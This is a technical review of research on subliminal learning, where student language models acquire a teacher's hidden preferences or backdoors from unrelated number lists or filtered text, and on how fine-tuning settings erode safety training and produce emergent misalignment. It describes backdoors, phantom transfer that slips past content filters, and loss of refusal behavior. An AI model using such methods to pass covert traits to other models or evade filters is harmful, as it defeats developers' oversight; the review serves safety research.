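Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why the shared start matters. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait by taking one small step downhill on some trait loss. If g is the gradient of that loss at the shared starting weights, the teacher moved by −εg, where ε is small. The student now sees inputs that have nothing to do with the trait and learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. Let J be the matrix of slopes that tells how those outputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about −εJg, and one gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by

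−ηε JᵀJg.

To first order, this changes the student's own trait loss by g · (−ηε JᵀJg), which equals

−ηε |Jg|².

The result is never positive, so imitating the teacher on any input cannot make the student worse at the trait. Imitation makes the student better at it unless Jg is zero, which means that the teacher's change did not affect those outputs.

A two-weight example shows how small the effect can be. Suppose the trait depends only on a weight a, and the number output is 0.1a + c. If the teacher's a rose by 1, its number output rose by 0.1. One step of imitation moves the student's a by 0.01η and its c by 0.1η, where η is the learning rate. Most of the student's movement is along c, which doesn't affect the trait, but a also moves toward the teacher's value.

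Large steps undermine the proof for both models. The calculation treats outputs as straight-line functions of the weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, who derive a similar result for a network with separate outputs for the task and the imitation, drop terms that grow with the square of the distance between student and teacher. A long student step can also overshoot. If the trait loss curves upward with curvature h along the step, a step of length ℓ lowers it only when

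ℓ < 2|g| cos φ / h,

where φ is the angle between the student's step and the downhill direction of the trait loss. The weaker the alignment, the shorter a step has to be for the guarantee to hold.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested what happens when the teacher moves too far from its starting weights, using a small digit-classification experiment from Cloud and colleagues. The teacher learns to classify digits with ten of its outputs, and a few extra outputs receive no training. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did and is trained only to match the extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes able to classify digits. Zhang and Chen raised the teacher's learning rate and kept the number of epochs fixed. The student's accuracy first rose along with the teacher's, then fell once the teacher had moved far from the shared starting weights.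 A high learning rate for the teacher can therefore weaken transfer, although a moderate one strengthens it because the teacher learns more.

The theorem also covers only the first step, whereas real students take hundreds. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) measured the alignment between the imitation gradient and the trait gradient throughout training in the digit experiment, using Adam, batches of 1,024 and 100 random seeds. The two gradients pointed in compatible directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Students still averaged 55.3% accuracy on digits, compared with about 10% by chance.

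To test whether this slight alignment was the cause, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each imitation gradient that lay along the trait gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before. They also tried a published defense that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, then gradually loosens this constraint. The defense reduced the early alignment but only delayed the learning, and accuracy still reached 49.0%.

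### A steady push toward the teacher's trait

A teacher that only follows a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Blank and colleagues address this case with steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that shift a model's behavior toward a trait when added to its internal activity. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference in its activity with and without the cat prompt, and found that fine-tuning gave the student a similar shift.

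Interventions on both the teacher and the student support a causal role for the vector. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the students no longer learned the preference. More than half of the trait disappeared when they replaced the student's activity along its own learned vector with the original model's. They call this way of learning the trait steering vector distillation.

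*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found this pattern only in part. Students imitated a steering vector when the researchers had applied one to the teacher, but not when the teacher had a system prompt instead. The two studies used different models and measured different vectors. Blank and colleagues took theirs from the activity the cat prompt caused during the number task, while Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about" followed by an animal's name. A student could imitate the prompt's effect during the number task without its own activity resembling the general concept of a cat.

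The student did not learn the preference when trained with plain SGD, even though its gradients had a small, consistent component along the teacher's vector. Blank and colleagues traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights, whose gradients were so large that they dominated each update.

Suppose one weight has gradients of about 100 that are unrelated to the trait, while a second has an average gradient of 0.01 toward the trait, with noise of 0.1. If training becomes unstable when any weight moves more than 0.0001 per step, SGD needs a learning rate of 0.000001, which moves the second weight toward the trait by only 0.00000001 per step on average. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which is about 0.1 for the second weight. With a learning rate of 0.0001, it moves that weight toward the trait by about 0.00001 per step on average, 1,000 times as far as SGD does.

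Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by running Adam for one epoch, recording how strongly it rescaled each weight's gradient, and using the recorded values in a new SGD run. The preference transferred even when they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same rescaling. Transfer therefore seems to depend mainly on keeping the largest gradients from dominating the updates, rather than on finely adjusting the step for each weight. The researchers also raised SGD's learning rate until its final training loss matched Adam's, but the preference still did not transfer. Loss on the number lists is thus a poor guide to whether a student has picked up the trait.

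### The inverted U and the learning rate

Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, because full fine-tuning did not produce it and LoRA produced it only at some ranks. They trained Qwen students on 10,000 lists for three epochs, with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 66 lists per update. The table shows how often the students' answers contained the target animal.

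| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

Nief and colleagues found that transfer follows an inverted U, rising and then falling with rank, with the peak at a different rank for each animal. But they trained every rank at the same learning rate, and low ranks need a higher one, so the low-rank students' weights probably changed too little. Feng and colleagues reproduced the inverted U at the shared rate, but when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%.

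Tuning the learning rate matters for any experiment that compares training settings. At a fixed learning rate, low-rank LoRA looked safe, but with a tuned rate it was the configuration most susceptible to copying the teacher's quirks. Tuning also changed which preferences transferred. Cloud and colleagues had found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer to Qwen, but Feng and colleagues found that it did in both of their runs at rank 1 with a suitable learning rate. Preferences for rabbits and frogs also transferred. These preferences needed higher learning rates than those for cats or owls, and they transferred only within a narrow range of rates. A preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

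Training settings may also explain why two studies of Llama disagree. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hadley and Gultepe, who used 30,000 lists per animal and chose their settings by a search, found that their Llama students named the target animal almost every time.

Feng and colleagues report results for each rank at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, excluding rates at which the student's writing broke down. These results show how much a student can acquire, but a developer would normally choose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out data. When Feng and colleagues chose rates this way, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins. For owls and dogs, the rates with the lowest held-out loss were too low for much of the preference to transfer at any rank. Ordinary tuning can therefore prevent transfer by accident,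 but a developer cannot count on this, because held-out loss does not distinguish the owl lists from the cat lists.

### Unique data and plain SGD

Training on more unique lists increased transfer at every LoRA rank. Feng and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists for three epochs, 25,800 for two, or 500,000 for one. With 10,000 lists, only low-rank students acquired the preference for cats, but with 500,000, students at every rank did, as did fully fine-tuned students. Subliminal learning therefore does not depend on LoRA, although full fine-tuning needs far more data. Transferring the preference for dogs through full fine-tuning took a million lists.

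Larger datasets also mean more updates, so Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 10,000 lists for 40 epochs, about 6,000 updates. The preference kept growing slowly, but in high-rank students it stayed weaker than in students of the same rank trained on 25,800 lists for two epochs, about 800 updates. In this case the number of distinct examples mattered more than the number of updates.

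The amount of unique data also accounts for much of the disagreement over adaptive optimizers:

| Study | Optimizer | Number lists | Did the preference transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Plain SGD | 10,000 | No |
| Nief and colleagues | Plain SGD | 10,000 | Yes, about as well as with AdamW |
| Feng and colleagues | Plain SGD | 10,000, repeated 30 times | No |
| Feng and colleagues | AdamW | 10,000, repeated 30 times | Yes |
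| Feng and colleagues | Plain SGD | 100,000 | Yes |

Feng and colleagues compared the two SGD runs after the same 4,500 updates, so extra steps do not explain why the larger dataset worked better. They used a learning rate of 3 for SGD and 0.0002 for AdamW. This gap is consistent with the explanation that gradients differ greatly between weights. A student can therefore acquire the trait without an adaptive optimizer, but using one reduces the amount of data needed.

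Nief and colleagues' result with 10,000 lists remains unexplained. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it with the same settings. Plain SGD does work in the digit experiment, so results from small networks are a poor guide to which optimizers spread a trait between language models.

### Why constraint can strengthen a weak signal

Feng and colleagues found that restricting how much a student can change can help it pick up hidden preferences. They trained high-rank students on 10,000 cat lists with penalties that shrink the LoRA matrices after every update. An L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each number, and an L2 penalty shrinks each number by a fixed proportion. The middle column shows an estimate of how many independent directions the change to a weight matrix effectively uses.

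| Student | Effective directions | Answers naming cats |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no penalty | 4.3 | 62% |
| Rank 128, no penalty | 36.6 | 0% |
| Rank 128, L1 penalty | 21.0 | 80% |
| Rank 128, L2 penalty | 1.4 | 78% |
| Rank 256, L1 penalty | 44.8 | 71% |
| Rank 256, L2 penalty | 1.6 | 79% |

The proposed explanation is that a student can fit the lists either by memorizing each one separately, which takes more changes with every new list, or by adopting the teacher's preference, which makes all the lists slightly more likely at once. Constraints and extra data both make the student less likely to memorize.

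The two-weight example can be extended to show this. Suppose there are N lists. The output for each list is 0.1a plus a private weight cᵢ that affects no other list. The teacher raised a by 1, so the student has to raise every output by 0.1. Whenever plain SGD trains on a list, it moves a by a tenth as much as it moves that list's private weight. If all the private weights end at the same value c, then

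a = 0.1Nc and 0.1a + c = 0.1,

which gives a = N/(N + 100).

A student that fits 10 lists perfectly acquires 9% of the teacher's change in a, compared with 50% for 100 lists and 99% for 10,000. Repeating the lists changes nothing once the student fits them, because N counts only distinct lists. Batch size doesn't affect the share either, because a moves in the same proportion to the private weights however the lists are grouped. A student without private weights, which a low rank roughly enforces, has to fit the lists through a alone, so it acquires the whole change even from a few lists.

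Penalties can have the same effect. Fitting every list through the weight a requires a total weight change of 1, compared with 0.1N through the private weights, so an L1 penalty favors a once there are more than ten lists. An L2 penalty applied directly to these weights would not help in this model. In LoRA, however, each weight change is a product of two trained matrices. If two numbers p and q have the product w, then p² + q² is smallest when both equal √w, which gives 2w. An L2 penalty on the factors therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the absolute size of their product, and for whole matrices it favors changes that use few directions. This would explain why the L2 students in the table ended up with little more than one direction.

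The simplified model leaves out most of what happens in a language model, including the randomness in the lists. It also makes low-rank changes look more essential than they are. Feng and colleagues fully fine-tuned a student on a million lists, and it named owls 86% of the time even though the changes to its weights were spread over about 1,900 effective directions per matrix.

If the implicit regularization from gradient noise worked like these explicit penalties, small batches would strengthen transfer. Feng and colleagues did not test this, since their number-list experiments all used an effective batch size of 66.

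### Batch size and random seeds

Nief and colleagues varied the batch size for rank-8 Qwen students. They describe the effect as similar to changing the teacher's sampling temperature, which controls how random its numbers are. Cat preferences transferred best when the teacher always output the most likely number, and eagle preferences when its output was more random. If the best batch size for transfer also differs between animals, no single batch size is safest for all traits.

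The experiment's listed settings include one learning rate and no rule for adjusting it to the batch size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of gradient noise. Clarke and colleagues' German-language backdoor transferred only at larger batch sizes, but this is also weak evidence about ordinary preferences, because the student had to pick out a rare set of examples.

The comparison of random seeds gives some indirect evidence about gradient noise. Nief and colleagues varied the seed the teacher used to write its lists separately from the seed used to train the student. Most of the variation in transfer came from the lists, so randomness in the order of training seems to matter less than which lists the teacher happened to write. The simple model of movement along a direction predicts this for runs that make one pass over the data. However, changing the batch size affects more than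 the order, so the result does not rule out an effect of batch size on transfer.

Repeating a training run on one dataset can make a result look more certain than it is. Experimenters would need several newly generated datasets for each batch size to find out whether batch size matters.

The system prompt can matter more than either seed. Nief and colleagues trained rank-8 students on wolf lists with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. The students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. Testing students under a different prompt from the one used in training could therefore hide transfer at every training setting being compared.

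### Phantom transfer

A weak signal can also pass through ordinary text. In phantom transfer, an experiment by Draganov and colleagues that Feng and colleagues repeated, a system prompt makes the teacher favor something such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The teacher then answers everyday instructions. A rule-based filter and a language model judge remove answers that reveal the preference, and the student trains on the rest.

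The trend with rank was milder than for number lists, but fully fine-tuned students were again the least susceptible. With the Catholicism data, students named Catholicism in 54% of their answers at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. An L2 penalty raised the rank-256 figure to 52%. Penalizing fully fine-tuned students for moving away from their original weights raised their figure only slightly, to about 20%.

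The choice of learning rate did less to prevent transfer here than it did for owls and dogs. Students at each LoRA rank acquired the preference across a range of learning rates, and choosing the rate by held-out loss gave mostly the same results as choosing it by how strongly the preference transferred. A developer who fine-tuned a student on these answers in the usual way would probably have passed the preference on to it.

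Phantom transfer also works between different model families, which suggests that part of the signal lies in the meaning of the text. Feng and colleagues listed words that hint at Catholicism without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found them in about 1 in 200 answers. In a sample, a newer judge model rejected about half of the answers with such words and 2% of the others. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, rank-1 students named Catholicism about half as often. Better filtering can therefore remove some of this signal, but number lists contain very little that a filter could detect.

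Mixing in clean answers weakened the transfer of a preference for Ronald Reagan at every rank, and a small share of poisoned answers had no effect. The total number of answers stayed the same, so the test does not separate the effect of the poisoned answers' share from that of their number. Still, clean answers may counteract a preference more than they counteract a backdoor, because they come from the same kinds of prompts as the poisoned ones, with no trigger to tell the two apart.

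### Traits that need more than one direction

A favorite animal may be an unusually simple trait. Feng and colleagues tested two traits that were more complex and found that the lowest ranks had no clear advantage. One teacher had learned to count letters in a text, and its students trained only on its answers to ordinary instructions. The students gained about the same accuracy from rank 1 to rank 128, and about half as much with full fine-tuning. The other teacher answered in French when a question contained a woman's name. Students learned this backdoor most strongly at ranks 3 to 8, less at ranks 1 and 2, and not at all with full fine-tuning.

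It took about three directions to reproduce the full effect of the French teacher's own change on the probabilities of French and English answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that lowering the rank strengthens transfer until the student has too few directions to represent the trait. The digit experiment is consistent with this, since a student that must tell ten digits apart did worst at the lowest ranks. With only one teacher per trait, Feng and colleagues could not tell whether the best rank depends on the trait or on the rank of the teacher's own adapter.

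Many of the detailed results also come from few repeated runs. The search over ranks and learning rates for the four animals used only one run per combination. Picking the best of several such runs tends to overstate how much transfer a rank allows, particularly if results vary as much between datasets as Nief and colleagues found. The broad contrast between low-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning is better supported, because it appeared for several animals and in phantom transfer.

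The clearest exception came when Feng and colleagues strengthened the signal by using number lists from a teacher with a trained steering vector instead of a prompt. Transfer was then about equal at all LoRA ranks, and full fine-tuning also worked with only 10,000 lists. Constraining training therefore seems to matter most when the signal is weak.

### What the optimizer carries forward

Some of the teacher's influence can remain outside the student's weights for a short time, because Adam's running average of recent gradients still includes those from the teacher's lists after the student has moved on to other data. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested this by training two copies of a small Qwen model, one on lists from a teacher with a preference for owls and one on neutral lists.

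Xu then copied only the running average from the first student to the second. This did not immediately change the second student's weights or answers, but further training on unrelated data gradually transferred the difference to its weights. Copying both the weights and the running average reproduced almost the whole effect. SGD with momentum showed the same delay, whereas plain SGD keeps no running average and applies each gradient directly to the weights.

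Later training also determined whether the stored influence raised or lowered the preference for owls. Xu continued training from the same difference in three ways, each designed to change its effect. The average effects were −0.658, 0.008 and 0.658 on a scale of the probability the model assigned to answers favoring owls. With ordinary data in random order, 29 of 42 continuations raised the preference and 13 lowered it. The practical size of the effect is uncertain because these continuations lasted only eight updates and Xu measured changes in probability, not how often the model named owls.

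With a common setting of β₁ = 0.9, a gradient loses half its weight in Adam's running average after about seven updates. That is roughly 430 examples at a batch size of 66, but 6,700 at a batch size of 1,024. So if a developer raises the batch size and leaves β₁ unchanged, a teacher's lists keep influencing the optimizer's updates over more of the later examples.

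## Do learning rate and batch size affect how much fine-tuning harms safety?

Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate or with smaller batches usually harms a model's safety more, although most experiments also change how far the weights move. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can make the models refuse less often, even when the new data is harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They measured the harmfulness rate, the share of harmful requests that got an answer GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

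| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama runs used the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. Qi and colleagues also tried a learning rate of 0.00005 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 when fine-tuning on Alpaca. Harmfulness generally rose with the higher learning rate and with smaller batches, which they attribute to larger and less stable updates.

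They did not match these runs on main-task performance or on how far the weights moved. Combining the smallest batch with the higher learning rate moves the weights about seven times as far as the recommended settings do, according to the Adam formula for noisy gradients. The experiment is therefore good evidence that careless settings are risky, but it provides little evidence about the effect of gradient noise.

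### Forgetting and learning

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe either because the model forgets its earlier safety training while learning something unrelated or because the new data itself teaches an unwanted trait. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the damage from harmless data as forgetting.

Forgetting should grow with the distance the weights move. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use a standard approximation for this. If safety training ended near a minimum of its own loss, and later fine-tuning changes the weights by Δ, then

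rise in safety loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ λ|Δ|²,

where H is the Hessian of the safety loss and λ is the sharpness. Doubling the distance can quadruple the damage, and a sharp minimum makes it worse. The approximation holds only near the minimum, so it can't predict the damage from a sevenfold increase in distance.

Learning a trait depends much more on the direction in which the weights move than on how far they move. In another experiment by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples raised Llama's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0% in only five updates at a learning rate of 0.00005. One epoch on Alpaca's roughly 50,000 examples takes about 390 updates at B = 128, and the rate reached only 16.1%. If Adam moves each weight by at most about the learning rate η per step, the weights could have moved about 30 times as far on Alpaca as on the ten harmful examples.

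If fine-tuning harms safety because the model forgets its safety training, a gentler run might reach the same task performance with smaller changes to the weights and preserve more of that training. If the model instead learns the unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data, it will probably still learn the trait in a gentler run that fits the data equally well.

### Safer settings at similar task performance

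In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) looked for settings that preserve safety without reducing performance. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B on Dolly at different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of gradient accumulation steps, and gave the slower-learning runs extra epochs. They measured performance with MT-Bench, a test of instruction following scored from 1 to 10. Their main safety measure was the share of 520 harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry".

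Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation each reduced unsafe answers at similar MT-Bench scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best combination cut unsafe answers from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, tuning these settings cut unsafe answers from 18.46% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

This is closer to a matched comparison than the experiment by Qi and colleagues, but the runs are only loosely matched. Kim and colleagues report an MT-Bench score of 3.88 for the standard Dolly model in one comparison and 4.46 in another, a larger gap than the one between the standard and tuned models. They also did not match the runs by loss on held-out Dolly examples. The standard run used batches of 8 on each of two processors, far below the 128 recommended for Llama-2, so some of the improvement may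 come from correcting a poor initial choice of batch size.

Results for three models trained on Dolly point to another cost. The jailbreak column covers requests disguised to get past a model's safety training.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers, harmful requests | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Score on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Standard | 15.96% | 57.50% | 80.48 |
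| Llama | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 48.85% | 74.76 |
| Llama | Weight averaging | 2.50% | 37.25% | 80.00 |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | Standard | 63.46% | 83.10% | 88.57 |
| Qwen | Tuned settings | 13.27% | 66.70% | 80.00 |
| Qwen | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 70.55% | 87.62 |
| Phi, 3 billion weights | Standard | 49.04% | 79.95% | 82.86 |
| Phi | Tuned settings | 18.27% | 65.65% | 77.62 |
| Phi | Weight averaging | 1.54% | 49.35% | 78.57 |

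All three tuned models did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts. They may have become less likely to answer in general, which would lower the share of unsafe answers without making the models any better at detecting dangerous prompts. The tuned models still gave unsafe answers to about half or more of the jailbreaks.

Weight averaging mostly avoided this cost. After each step, the method updates a running average of the weights:

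new average = m × (old average) + (1 − m) × (current weights).

The best compromise was m = 0.25. At m = 0.4, unsafe answers disappeared, but the MT-Bench score fell to 3.29. It is unclear why the method works so well. By this formula, an average with m = 0.25 lags only a third of a step behind the current weights, which should barely change the model. Kim and colleagues say the method prevents large departures from the original weights, so their procedure may keep the model closer to those weights than the formula implies.

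Other results support the explanation that fine-tuning harms safety by moving the weights away from their original values. Unsafe answers increased with the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the original weights, safety disappeared at a noise level where general performance was declining only slowly. Random noise contains nothing for the model to learn, so moving the weights is evidently enough to destroy safety behavior. LoRA and gradient clipping both restrain the updates. LoRA reduced unsafe answers to 3.72% and gradient clipping reduced them to 9.62%, though both also lowered the score on harmless prompts to 73.33.

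However, an L2 penalty on large weight changes barely helped. Unsafe answers fell only to 14.42% on Dolly and stayed at 18.46% on Alpaca, while MT-Bench scores dropped by more than half a point on both. How far the weights move in total therefore doesn't fully explain the loss of safety, and some directions of change probably matter much more than others.

The choice of data also made a large difference. Training on 15,000 examples from another harmless dataset, ORCA, produced no unsafe answers, while training on a similar number from Dolly made 15.96% of answers unsafe. The ORCA model's MT-Bench score was 4.83, so it had not simply failed to learn.

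### Learning rate and biased forgetting

Ung and colleagues studied forgetting in a more controlled setting. They trained the 7-billion-weight base version of Llama-2 on a safety task and then a capability task, or in the opposite order. The capability tasks were sets of science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks involved recognizing toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well to criticism of unsafe remarks. Each stage lasted 100 steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

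The models lost more accuracy on safety tasks than on capability tasks. Accuracy on the stereotype questions fell by 43 percentage points after training on the science questions, while accuracy on the science questions fell by only 1 point after training on the stereotype questions. Part of the 43-point drop may be lost reasoning ability, because many of the stereotype questions also test whether a model can draw an answer from context.

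In experiments by Ung and colleagues, a higher learning rate on the capability task caused more forgetting of the safety task. They tested rates up to 0.00002 and kept the number of steps fixed, so the higher rates moved the weights farther and may also have taught the capability task better. They did not compare runs at equal performance on the capability task, and they note that a low rate might harm that performance.

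Using a higher learning rate during the safety task reduced later forgetting for two of the safety tasks, as expected if higher rates lead to flatter minima, but increased it for toxic statements. Ung and colleagues suspect that the model had not learned the toxic statements task properly at the lowest rate. Its accuracy on that task was 73% at a rate of 0.000001, compared with about 90% at 0.00001, so it had less to forget.

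They also measured sharpness after the first task. It was much higher for two of the three safety tasks than for the capability tasks. Across all six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Flatness therefore seems to help a model retain what it has learned. It could also protect a backdoor from later clean training, though they did not test this.

Forgetting also affected some groups more than others. Ung and colleagues call this biased forgetting and measure it as the drop in a group's accuracy minus the average drop. The largest gap was 10 percentage points, for toxic statements about Muslims after training on common-sense questions. The researchers list batch size among the factors they study but report results only for learning rate. They measured the group gaps at only one learning rate and one batch size, so the study does not show whether either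 setting changes these gaps.

A third round of training on 5% of the safety data nearly restored the original performance. This suggests that much of the safety training was still recoverable after the fine-tuning.

### How much safety scores vary

The difference in safety between two training settings may be no larger than the difference between two runs with the same settings. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. They trained small Llama and Mistral models on Dolly and Alpaca with LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests.

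Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe with every seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained for four epochs on Dolly fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests across seeds. Some of this variation comes from training and some from randomness in the generated answers, so a nine-point difference between two batch sizes, with one run each, would be weak evidence that batch size matters. Kim and colleagues report single scores with no range across seeds, but they found large reductions in scores on harmful requests in three models, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

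Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the training questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This harmed safety far less than training on the original answers, and one epoch on the self-generated Dolly answers improved it. They conclude that the new content of the data harms safety more than the mechanics of fine-tuning do.

The result is also indirect evidence about gradient noise. If a model with probabilities p(y) samples an answer y and then trains on it, the average gradient at the start is

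the sum over y of p(y)∇log p(y) = ∇(the sum over y of p(y)) = ∇1 = 0.

The individual gradients are not zero, so the first updates are almost entirely noise. A run that mostly added noise apparently did little harm to safety at these settings. This inference weakens over five epochs because the model can memorize its particular answers. It also assumes that the model sampled those answers from its ordinary probabilities.

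Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose settings by performance on the fine-tuning task before they compare safety. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on five datasets for five epochs, with two LoRA ranks and two choices of which layers to adapt. They did not compare learning rates or batch sizes. For four of the datasets they could check answers automatically, and they selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. Some of the results:

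| Model | Task | Accuracy, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights | Math problems | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Yes/no questions | 42.1% → 87.3% | 9.4% → 17.1% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights | Math problems | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion weights | Multiple-choice science | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |

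Safety generally worsened during the first one or two epochs and then recovered, while task accuracy kept improving. A comparison that stops every run after one epoch could therefore exaggerate the lasting harm of a setting that learns quickly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues have no explanation for the recovery. If the weights kept moving away from their starting point, the distance they moved can't explain it on its own.

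The result in the last row of the table is partly a measurement error. After training on multiple-choice questions, the Qwen model often answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A learning rate high enough to make a model incoherent could produce a similar false rise in harmfulness, so experimenters need to check that the answers make sense. Results also depend on the choice of test. After training on math problems, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

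### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment (Betley et al., 2025), a model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes gave harmful replies to ordinary remarks such as "I am bored". Because this training data contains bad behavior, the model may be learning a general tendency to behave badly as well as forgetting its safety training.

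Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* whether broad misalignment depends on how a model reaches a given training loss. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi models with LoRA on bad advice about money, medicine and cars, among other datasets. In most cases, misalignment outside the narrow training domain grew as the model learned the data better, roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the training loss.

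They then trained one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice with different learning rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. If schedules led to different solutions, one run might have a lower training loss than another but still score better on alignment. Zhang and colleagues looked for the largest such exception, on an alignment scale from 0 to 100:

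| Test questions | Number of questions | Largest exception | Correlation between loss and alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original misalignment questions | 24 | 16.1 points | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 24 | 9.9 points | 0.42 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 points | 0.51 |
| Harmful requests | 24 | 14.4 points | 0.44 |
| Harmful requests | 320 | 1.5 points | 0.84 |

The exceptions nearly vanished with larger test sets, so they were probably measurement noise. Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to a true matched comparison, because it compares alignment at equal or lower training loss. But it covers only one model and one dataset, and it did not vary batch size. Schedules with the same peak learning rate and repeated cycles also produced very similar loss curves, so they may have been too alike to reach different solutions. Even if the result holds, a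 higher learning rate can increase misalignment by making the model fit the bad data faster.

Forgetting probably contributes as well. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. On the larger test sets, the misaligned models tended to do worst on questions that the pretrained model, before any safety training, also did badly on. The correlations were weak, around 0.3, so a return to the pretrained model's behavior explains only a small part of the pattern.

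### Why the broad solution is easier

In principle, a model could learn to give bad financial advice and remain well behaved otherwise. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared this narrow solution with the broad one in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo's team found the broad solution much easier to reach, based on tests of efficiency and stability. In general terms, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps its low loss when something disturbs the weights.

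An example with two weights shows the role of efficiency. Suppose the badness of a model's financial advice is 2a + f, where a controls a general tendency to give bad advice and f affects only finance. On other topics the badness is 2a. Both weights start at zero, and fitting the training data requires a financial badness of 1. The broad solution, a = 0.5, requires half as much movement as the narrow solution, f = 1. Plain gradient descent moves a twice as fast as f and ends at a = 0.4 and f = 0.2, so the badness on other topics is 0.8.

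Throughout training, badness on other topics is 80% of badness on finance. As long as training stays stable, it therefore depends only on how well the model fits the financial data, not on the schedule or batch size. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' findings. The optimizer can matter more than either. If Adam moved both weights equally, they would end at one third each, and badness on other topics would be 0.67. Regularization probably strengthened hidden preferences in student models for a similar reason.

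If the narrow solution is also less stable, gradient noise could push a model out of it and toward the broad one. Small batches and high learning rates would then increase misalignment even at equal training loss. The schedule experiment showed no sign of this, but a proper test would have to vary batch size.

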